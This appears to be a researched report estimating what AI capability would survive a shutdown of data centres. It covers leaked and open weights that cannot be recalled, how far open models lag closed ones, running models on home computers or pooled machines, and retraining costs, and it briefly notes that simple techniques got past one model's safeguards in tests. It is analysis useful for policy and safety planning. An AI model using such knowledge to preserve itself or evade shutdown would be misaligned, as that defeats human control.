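Once a stolen or leaked copy of a closed model is in circulation, the model is as hard to withdraw as an open one. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted a public download link. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model. Neither model was among the most advanced at the time, and developers now guard their best weights more closely. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can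 leave the systems that hold them. Such limits work better on large files. At 10 megabits a second, a file as large as Kimi K3 would take two weeks to copy out.

Developers also have reasons to keep old models. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases. So when a company "retires" a model, users lose access but the files usually remain.

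Bombing or burning data centres could erase a closed model, but only if it destroyed every copy, including any backups stored away from the main sites. Nobody outside the company that owns the model is likely to know where those backups are.

### Open weights: no way to recall them

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, contrasts closed and open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. After an open release, the developer permanently loses these options, because anyone can copy the files, pass them on, strip out the safeguards and run the model on a private system.

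Moonshot AI has little legal power to take back its weights either. The licence in its *Kimi-K3* lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute them free of charge. Companies that earn more than 20 million dollars a year and sell access to models need a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name. The licence has no clause for recalling the weights, and even if a court cancelled it, the files would still be on people's drives.

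Copies of a released model spread quickly. On 27 July 2026, the day Willison wrote about the release of the weights, seven companies were already offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Artificial Analysis lists 18 hosted versions of K3.1 Pro and 29 of GLM-5.3, although one company can appear more than once. Most people get the files from Hugging Face, an American platform, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* also links to ModelScope, a Chinese one. A government that forced one platform to remove a model could not give orders to the other.

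Hugging Face's download counter is the most direct evidence of how many copies exist. In spring 2026, it showed 5.35 million downloads for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, a model with 1.1 trillion weights. The counter normally covers the previous 30 days. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) counts a total of 4.3 million downloads in 30 days for fifteen notable models released between mid-June and mid-July. That total includes only downloads from the developers' original pages, not from copies uploaded by other users.

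These figures overstate the number of copies, probably by a lot. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, so a company whose servers fetch the same model every time they restart can add thousands to the total. Even so, if only one download of Kimi K2.5 in a thousand left a complete copy on somebody's drive, that month alone produced more than 5,000 copies, any of which could be used to make more.

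Not every open model is this likely to survive. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of the models on its platform have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. An obscure model might well disappear if the platform and a few servers were lost. But the strongest open models are among the most copied, and they are the ones that matter if the aim is to remove a dangerous capability.

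If every large data centre closed, many copies of open models would go offline too, because the companies that host them use those buildings. Copies in universities, offices and homes would remain, and their owners could share them on physical drives.

### How far public models are behind

A shutdown thorough enough to destroy every closed model would still leave the world with the best open-weight models. The capability lost would depend on how far these lag behind the best closed models. Several groups have measured this lag, and their estimates range from about three to ten months.

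Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. The lag between that date and the day in question averaged four months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months, using data since January 2023.

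The size of the lag depends heavily on the word "significantly". Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times, each time on a random resample of the results. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model beat the older one in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a generous standard. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, but Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 in November 2025. By the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

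The lag appears to be longer in computer security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) finds that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. The score comes from a cyber version of the index, which Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them test how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also records a lag of about seven months in interpreting photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

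AISI tested the cyber skills of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, in two ways. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer exercises in which a model has to work its way through a simulated company network, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer of these exercises and cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks security skill or persistence. In 2025, AISI measured lags of six to ten months.

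A separate 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks produced the largest estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. It divided each benchmark into score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each level. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several levels in September 2024, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 passed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. The recent lag was four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones, whose questions the organisers don't publish.

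Open models do so much worse on questions nobody has seen most likely because their developers train more heavily on tasks resembling the public tests, or fail to remove all the test questions from their training data. Either would raise public scores without a matching improvement in real work. Epoch AI gives the same problem as a reason why its own four-month figure may be too low. Private tests can also underrate open models, because testers often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty settings there can lower the scores.

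The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to what a surviving model could do, since real problems are not in anyone's training data. On this evidence, the lag in late 2026 is more likely to be six to ten months than four. The US government's estimates are also in the upper part of the range. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3's cyber skills significantly weaker than those of the newest closed models.

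It is less clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The 17-benchmark analysis finds that it was smallest in January 2025 and has widened since. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that open models are catching up faster. It divides recent history into three eras, each beginning with the release of a closed model, and reports that the time open models took to match that model roughly halved from one era to the next. In the latest era, Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The two results can both be true, because closed developers can move well beyond an era's first model while open developers are catching up with it. Cloutier and colleagues also say they still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests.

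### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these measurements compare models that testers could use. Closed developers also have models they have not released, for reasons of safety, business or competition, and these may be better than any released model. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-4 only 218 days after it finished training the model. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable.

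The delay between training and release adds to the lag. If the best open-weight model matches what closed developers were selling six months ago, and they finished training that product four months before they sold it, the public is ten months behind what exists inside the laboratories. Open developers also hold models back. TechNode mentions that Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own services before it released the weights. That narrows the gap between the companies, but it doesn't give the public access to any more weights.

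Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how long restricting access to a model can keep a capability scarce. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations because it could build complete cyberattacks without human help. About five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in such a finding, but Epoch AI reported similar abilities in October. It found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

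So if somebody had shut down and erased every closed model in the autumn of 2026, the world would have lost less than a year of AI progress, though a year now contains more progress than it used to. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimates that the model is at least four months behind, and more likely six. That lag is shorter than before, thezvi writes, but "the months are denser now".

### What a surviving copy is worth

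A model file does nothing by itself, and running the largest models takes expensive equipment. The Dell page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists one compatible Dell machine, a server with Nvidia's B300 chips. According to the website Noqta, Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips for serving the model to customers. Most owners of a copy have neither the equipment nor the skills to run it, although smaller models need much less of both.

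The software needed to run a saved model is easy to get. Moonshot AI points users to free programs for running Kimi K3 and gives the few lines of commands needed. Anyone with suitable machines and some experience could restart the model from a saved copy without asking Moonshot.

Shutting down data centres would still greatly reduce the use of open models. Fireworks, one of the companies that host them, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Scattered private machines could not come close to replacing that. Even though the files survived, closing the data centres would help a great deal if the danger comes from millions of copies working at once, but much less if a few copies are enough to do the harm.

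A surviving model started in 2030 would also be no more capable than it was in 2026. Its owner could give it better tools or a little extra training, and AISI believes its tests slightly understate what open models can do because the testers made no special effort to get the best out of them. But these gains would be modest compared with those from a new generation of models, which somebody would have to train.

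In the meantime, people could prepare for what the old models can do. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Once programmers fix a flaw, an attacker with last year's model can't exploit it. This works best while the defenders have better models than the attackers. A shutdown that erased the closed models but left the open ones would end that advantage.

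## What surviving models could do on ordinary computers

If every large data centre were off but homes and offices still had electricity, the open-weight models on private drives would have to run on phones, laptops, gaming computers, and the workstations and small servers that companies and universities own. The size of a machine's memory determines which models it can hold. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip reads from that memory, largely determines how fast they run.

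### Which models fit

A model with 32 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes by the file-size formula. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500 in August 2025 according to Epoch AI, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Running the model also takes memory for a cache of intermediate results for all the text so far. Epoch AI allows slightly more than 4 bits per weight, about 7 gigabytes of cache for 8,000 tokens, and 2 gigabytes for other software. The total is about 26.5 gigabytes, so the model fits. The largest model that fits on this card has about 40 billion weights.

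The cache grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI estimates that it would need about 16 gigabytes at 20,000 tokens, and the same model would no longer fit. Newer models and software have eased this limit. The software company Quesma quotes a user who ran a 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090 at 6 bits per weight, with room for 123,000 tokens, using only 28 of the card's 32 gigabytes.

At 4 bits, a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes, which would almost fill 16 such cards. Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-weight model from Moonshot AI, is about 594 gigabytes, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models*. It would need 19 cards, which would cost nearly $50,000 at the 2025 price and draw about 11 kilowatts, more than an ordinary household circuit can carry. A single server with eight data-centre chips of 141 gigabytes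 each would hold the model easily, and many companies and universities own one.

The best open-weight models are becoming too large for home hardware. Kimi K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At 1.56 terabytes, it would fill the memory of 49 gaming graphics cards.

### How fast they run

To produce a token for one user, the chip has to read every weight it needs from memory. This sets a ceiling on speed:

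maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

The RTX 5090 reads its memory at about 1.8 terabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 110 tokens a second with a model whose weights take up 16 gigabytes. That is far faster than anyone can read. An office computer without a graphics card might read its memory at 80 gigabytes a second and produce five tokens a second with the same model. A recent phone is slower than that, but it could produce perhaps 30 tokens a second with a 4-billion-parameter model, which takes up only 2 gigabytes.

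Measured speeds are well below the ceiling. Quesma's user got 50 tokens a second from the 27-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 20 gigabytes at 6 bits per weight, giving a ceiling of about 89 tokens a second. Part of the difference arises because the chip must also read the cache. But 50 tokens a second is close to what a data centre offers a single customer. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* records 64 tokens a second from hosting companies for a newer Alibaba model of the same size.

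The formula also explains why laptops became much more useful after 2025. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists the best open-weight model that ran at five tokens a second or more on the top MacBook Pro of each period. For over a year, the limit was a model with 70 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, the laptop had to read about 40 gigabytes for every token, so a bandwidth of 400 gigabytes a second allowed at most ten tokens a second. A larger model would have been too slow to use.

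Developers got round this with sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. The machine still needs enough memory for all the weights but reads far fewer of them at each step. On a fixed version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests, the best laptop model scored 10 points in May 2024, 14 in March 2025, 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. The last score overstates the laptop version's performance because it is for the full-precision model, while the laptop version stores many of the weights at about 2 bits each.

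Sparsity also makes it practical to run very large models outside a data centre. Kimi K2 Thinking uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, or 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. Willison reports 15 tokens a second on two linked Mac Studios, desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. That is less than a third of the theoretical limit of about 50 tokens a second, which assumes that the machines take turns and each read about 0.8 terabytes a second from memory. At 15 tokens a second, the model is slow for an agent but quite usable for a patient person.

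### How far a home computer is behind the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one gaming card with the best models anywhere. It drew a trend line through each group's top scores and measured the average time gap between the lines. It found that the gaming-card models lagged by 6 to 12 months overall.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a mixture of tests | 6.3 months |
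| MMLU-Pro | broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

These four results overlap. The Intelligence Index at that time included both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so its lag was bound to be similar to theirs. LM Arena is the only separate measure, and its lag is the longest. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

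In Epoch AI's data, Microsoft's Phi-4, a model with 15 billion weights from December 2024, scored 57.5% on GPQA-Diamond, above the 49% of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. But users of LM Arena rated Phi-4 below the GPT-4 of June 2023. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which is small enough for a phone, was similarly uneven. It beat GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond with 61%, yet scored only 52% on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4o scored 74%. A small model can learn to reason through a certain kind of question, but it can store fewer facts than a large one.

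Measurements from 2026 give lags between about 5 and 16 months. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 set to medium effort, and that Google's Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 set to low effort. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier. But Quesma, using a different set of scores from Artificial Analysis, puts Gemma 4 31B level with models from late 2024, about 16 months before its release. Epoch AI's combined index also gives a less favourable result than the April comparison. A 35-billion-parameter Alibaba model from February 2026 scored 144.9 on the index, below the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

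The shortest lag comes from August 2026. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) reports that this model was within one point of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, at 51, had matched GPT-5.4 from early March. By that standard, Qwen 3.8 27B, which runs on a gaming card, was about five months behind GPT-5.4. The best closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

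This result did not hold up well when the tests changed. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA-Diamond because the best models had nearly solved it, and added more private tests "to prevent gaming". After a larger revision in the autumn, the index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, according to Raschka (2026), who catalogues the designs of AI models. On this version, Qwen3.8 27B now scores 20, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November.

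As Raschka cautions, scores from different versions are not directly comparable, and a harder test lowers everyone's score. But the small model's score also fell relative to the top score, from 87% of it in the summer to 31% in November. Newly released closed models account for some of that drop. Most of it probably comes from longer and less familiar tasks, on which small models are weaker than the older tests suggested. For everyday questions and short programming jobs, a home computer in late 2026 is perhaps six months to a year behind the frontier. For long independent work it is further behind, and nobody has measured by how much.

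Models that run on a home computer normally catch up with a given frontier model in six to twelve months, because developers keep training better small models, often on the outputs of large ones. If a shutdown stopped that training, the gap would stay about as it was on the day the data centres closed.

### Why the same performance keeps getting cheaper

The lag is short because the computing needed for a given level of performance falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured this using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. For each model, it multiplied the number of tokens used on a benchmark by the lowest market price, so a model with cheap tokens had no advantage if it needed many more of them. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models offering the best value, and about half as fast among all models.

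Better software accounts for only some of that decline, since competition and better chips also lower prices. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so none can charge much above cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year from better models and methods. If the number of cards needed falls at the same rate, a job that takes 16 gaming cards today would take one in about two and a half years, even if the cards themselves don't improve.

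How quickly prices fall varies greatly with the level of performance. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. New abilities start out expensive, and developers then find many cheaper ways to reproduce them. The decline seems to have continued in 2026. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within three points of Claude Fable 5 at about a third of its cost per task, though the lower cost may partly reflect pricing decisions.

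A shutdown would slow this trend considerably, because most of the savings come from training new models that need fewer weights to do the same work as old ones.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, even though the price of reaching any given score fell. Developers spent the savings on larger models and longer reasoning. The best performance at any moment therefore remains expensive, so the newest models would be the first lost in a shutdown.

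### What the weights hold and what needs computing at scale

The weights contain what the model has learned, including facts, languages, and how to write programs and find errors in them. A single copy running on one graphics card has all of this. Large-scale computing makes it possible to run more copies, run them faster, and make more attempts at a problem. How much a shutdown would affect a task depends on which of these the task requires.

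Qwen3.8 27B scores 10 on the current Intelligence Index when it answers without reasoning first, and 16, 18 and 20 with increasing amounts of reasoning. The weights are the same each time, so half of the top score comes from the extra computation done while answering.

A home computer can supply that computing. At its highest setting, Qwen3.8 27B takes 28.8 minutes per task at 64 tokens a second, or about 110,000 tokens. A gaming card running at 50 tokens a second would take 37 minutes to do the same task and use a few cents' worth of electricity. The Decoder reports that other models need fewer tokens, with averages per task from 24,000 for Inkling Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, to 78,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Frontier models can also be slow. In a test of office work by Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5 took 36 minutes and 103 steps per task at maximum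 effort.

So one person with one difficult task would lose quality and a little time, but someone who needs many attempts would lose much more. Suppose a model solves a problem only once in a thousand tries of 110,000 tokens each. A thousand tries would take almost 26 days on one gaming card, but a data centre could run them all at once and finish within the hour. A card with enough memory for their caches can also run a few agents at once, but a thousand agents working around the clock would need hundreds of cards, and few private owners have that many.

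Services with millions of users would mostly disappear. Data-centre chips are efficient because they read a model's weights once to serve many requests at the same time, and a home user with a single request cannot do this. Cloutier and colleagues report 40 trillion tokens a day for the hosting company Fireworks, or about 460 million a second. If gaming cards had to generate all of these tokens, each serving one user at 50 tokens a second, it would take over nine million cards.

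The true number is probably much lower, since most of the tokens are input, which models process faster than they generate output. In Artificial Analysis' tests of Qwen3.8 27B, only about 1.3% of the tokens were output. At that ratio, about 120,000 cards could generate the output, and additional cards would be needed to process the input. But this estimate covers only one company, and the cards would be running a smaller model than many of its customers use.

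Organisations with their own servers would be much better placed than households. A university with one eight-chip server could run a trillion-weight model and share it among many people, because the server can process many requests together using the same copy of the weights. That might preserve the most important uses for a hospital or a software company, but anyone with harmful plans and a similar budget could also keep using such a model.

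### Pooling home computers over the internet

People could try to make up for the lost data centres by combining their own machines. The simplest way is to give each computer a complete small model and a separate piece of work. The computers then hardly need to communicate, so an ordinary home connection is enough. A hundred thousand gaming cards, each generating 50 tokens a second, would produce 5 million tokens a second. Such a pool could translate a library or check a large collection of programs for errors.

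A model too big for any one machine is much harder to run. The usual method is to split its layers, the successive steps of the calculation, into consecutive groups and put one group on each computer. For every token, each computer finishes its part and sends the result to the next. Kimi K2 Thinking would need a chain of 19 homes with one RTX 5090 each.

The delay between the homes then matters more than the speed of the cards. If a message takes 40 milliseconds to reach the next home, 19 links add about three-quarters of a second to every token. Each home passes on a result of perhaps 14 kilobytes, which takes about 6 milliseconds to send over a connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. The chain would produce just over one token a second. The 110,000-token task that takes 37 minutes with a small model on one card would take more than a day.

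Bandwidth becomes a problem when the model has to read a long document. For 100,000 tokens, each home would have to pass on about 1.4 gigabytes, which would take almost ten minutes at the same upload speed, even with all the links working in parallel. Splitting every layer across all the machines, as engineers do inside a server, would be far slower over the internet. An exchange inside a server takes millionths of a second, but over the internet, in a model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer, the exchanges would add nearly five seconds to each token.

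To reduce the delay, a small model on the user's own computer can guess the next few tokens and the chain can check them all in one pass, which might make it a few times faster. The chain can also work on many conversations at once, with each home handling a different one at any moment, so its total output could be respectable even though every user waits. But if one owner switches off their computer, the chain stops until another machine has loaded that part of the model and rebuilt its cache. Most gaming cards also have much less than 32 gigabytes of memory, so a real chain would be longer and slower than this one.

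A pool of home computers could therefore replace some of the lost data-centre capacity for work that divides into small independent pieces. For a single long line of reasoning, a user would usually do better with a weaker model on one graphics card than with a trillion-weight model split among computers across a country.

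## Whether lost capabilities could be trained again

If a shutdown erased every closed model, people would still have copies of the best open-weight models, which are roughly six to ten months behind the best closed ones. The capabilities gained in those months would be lost until someone trained them again. The time this took would depend mainly on how many chips were left and whether anyone could still make more.

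### What training needs besides chips

To train lost capabilities again, a developer needs chips, data, a working method, experienced people and a lot of money. Switching off the data centres only makes the chips unavailable until someone turns them back on. Destroying the buildings would also destroy the chips and perhaps some of the data.

Most of the training text is easy to keep. Ten trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, take up about 40 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Anyone can download good public collections. Developers guard other data more closely, such as the automatically scored tasks they use in the later stages of training. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). A shutdown thorough enough to erase a company's weights might also erase its closely guarded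 data.

Methods spread even when companies try to keep them secret, and it helps rivals a great deal to know that something can be done. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and copy it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months using limited public information. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek may have used only a tenth as much computing for its version.

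Some know-how never gets into a paper. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, some people suspect that it lacked improvements other laboratories had found. Keeping a large cluster running also takes know-how. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Engineers do write some of this know-how down. The AI company Imbue trained a model with 70 billion weights in a few months with a small team, then published a guide covering everything from setting up the cluster to recovering from errors.

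The people who know how to train advanced AI would survive a shutdown, but they might struggle to fund another training run. Investors pay for these runs because they expect to sell the model to millions of users, which would be impossible without data centres. A government that wanted the capability for its own use would not depend on those sales.

### How fast the computing requirement falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. They scored around 200 models with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, then compared the leading models' scores with the computing used to train them. More computing explained part of the improvement over time, and they attributed the rest to better software, which here includes better data.

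The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Anson Ho, who also wrote Epoch AI's February article, reports a range of 2 to 50 times a year across families of models. One problem is that the calculation assumes all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Ho's best guess is about 10 times a year when the later stages of training are included, again with a range of 2 to 50.

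*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three lower estimates, each a factor of roughly 3 to 4 a year. One is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Another, from Gundlach and colleagues, is based on the price of running models, not on the computing used to train them, so the three agree less than they seem to.

The highest estimates, of 16 to 20 times a year or more, are for catch-up progress. Researchers measure it by picking a level of capability, finding the first model to reach it, and tracking how little computing later models needed to do the same. Catch-up progress is closer to what would happen after a shutdown, when people would be trying to regain something they knew was possible. But each trend line is based on a handful of models, and some of the results are absurd, such as one of 30,000 times a year that Ho mentions. Later models may also be better prepared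 for the particular tests. And a model that reasons at length before answering can get by with less training but needs more computing to run, which offsets some of the saving.

Part of the catch-up also comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Epoch AI thinks this can reduce the computing needed severalfold. If the best models were gone, developers could not generate more answers from them. They could still distil the surviving open-weight models, but that would mostly help them match those models, which would fall short of the capability they were trying to recover.

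However, a model's past answers can also be stored as files. Epoch AI notes that a developer can distil DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens of its output, which would take up about 16 gigabytes. It also suggests that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from conversations with Claude. A rival with such data could recover part of a model's ability even after its owner had deleted every copy of the weights.

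### A worked example

Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, a model of the same capability would need 36 times less computing two years later, or about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% use, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so ten thousand of them would finish in about 40 days. (Developers who train in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve that.)

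The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | FLOP needed after two years | Time on 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years |
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 12 months |
| 3 times | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 months |
| 6 times | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 40 days |
| 10 times | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2 weeks |
| 20 times | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 days |

Ten thousand H100-equivalents is about 0.05% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. The 40-day run would also be affordable. In *Orion-100B*, Steffen Cruz of the company Macrocosmos gives a mid-2026 rental price of about $50 an hour for a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Each server equals roughly 18 H100s, so the run would cost something like $27 million. Prices would presumably be much higher after a shutdown.

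If a single very large site survived, developers would hardly need better software to train lost models again. If speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, the site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents that none of the five hyperscalers owns could repeat the whole Grok 4 run in about two weeks. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs every month. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

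Grok 4 dates from 2025, and newer models take more computing to train. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* puts Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud at about 10²⁷ FLOP each, which would double all the times in the table. This is an outsider's estimate, based on how much computing the companies probably had.

### Whether the requirement would keep falling

The sixfold rate comes from a period when developers had more computing every year and used much of it to find better methods. Epoch AI reports that AI companies use most of their computing for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind the GLM models, also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can copy ideas from richer rivals. A shutdown would remove the machines needed for this research as well as those needed for training.

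Small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones because some methods show their full benefit only at large scale. Epoch AI describes a comparison of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing to reach the same result. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 26 times less. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, it would need more than 20,000 times less, but this is a very long extrapolation because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

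Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that one small test would be enough if a method saved the same proportion of compute at every scale, but that researchers have to test at many sizes if the saving changes with scale. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who says that many ideas look good in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. After a shutdown, researchers would still have ideas but would find it harder to tell which ones work.

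Using the sixfold figure raises another problem. If much of the measured progress came from running a few known methods at ever larger scale, progress would slow as soon as the scale stopped growing, even if every researcher kept working.

Progress would probably continue, though. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before the article without much growth in the computing used for training, most likely because of better data. Preparing data also takes computing, but much of that work could continue on small clusters. A shortage of chips also pushes developers to use computing more efficiently, as DeepSeek's work shows.

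No one has measured how fast software improves when computing shrinks. For a severe shutdown, it seems safer to assume that software becomes more efficient by a factor of two or three a year than by a factor of six. At that rate, ten thousand surviving chips could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in five to twelve months, starting two years after the shutdown. The capability would therefore be lost for about two and a half to three years, or less if somebody had more chips and started sooner.

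Chinese developers provide a rough comparison. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI, yet the best Chinese models were only months behind the most advanced ones. That suggests a tenfold loss of computing need not set AI development back many years. But the Chinese companies could copy more advanced work, including by training on other models' answers, and after a thorough shutdown there would be no more advanced models to copy.

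### Training across several data centres

Training normally needs thousands of chips close together because they exchange results at every step. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and uses a different batch of text to calculate how every weight should change. The groups then average their changes before starting the next step.

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model with 671 billion weights and an upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Each exchange of data between computers would take about eight days, and training would need about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

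In DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group trains alone for up to 500 steps and then shares only the total change in its weights. This cuts the traffic by a factor of 500, which reduces the communication time from 5,000 years to ten. If the groups also send each number with 4 bits instead of 32, it falls to a little over a year. Newer versions send the model in pieces while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting.

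The groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the work. Going from one group to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing. Epoch AI estimates that if that trend continued, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as a run in one place. However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites work in which the method became more effective as models grew and, in certain settings, beat ordinary training.

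AI companies can use such methods to link their own data centres, which have far better connections than homes do. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed of a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt training run could be spread over a dozen sites.

Newer methods also make a run harder to interrupt. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, describes a method that lets each group of chips train at its own pace, while a central program merges only the results that arrive in time. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, the chips did useful work 40% of the time when they were all in one group, even though the system could continue with fewer chips after a failure. With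 16 groups, this rose to 86%, and some part of the system was training 99% of the time.

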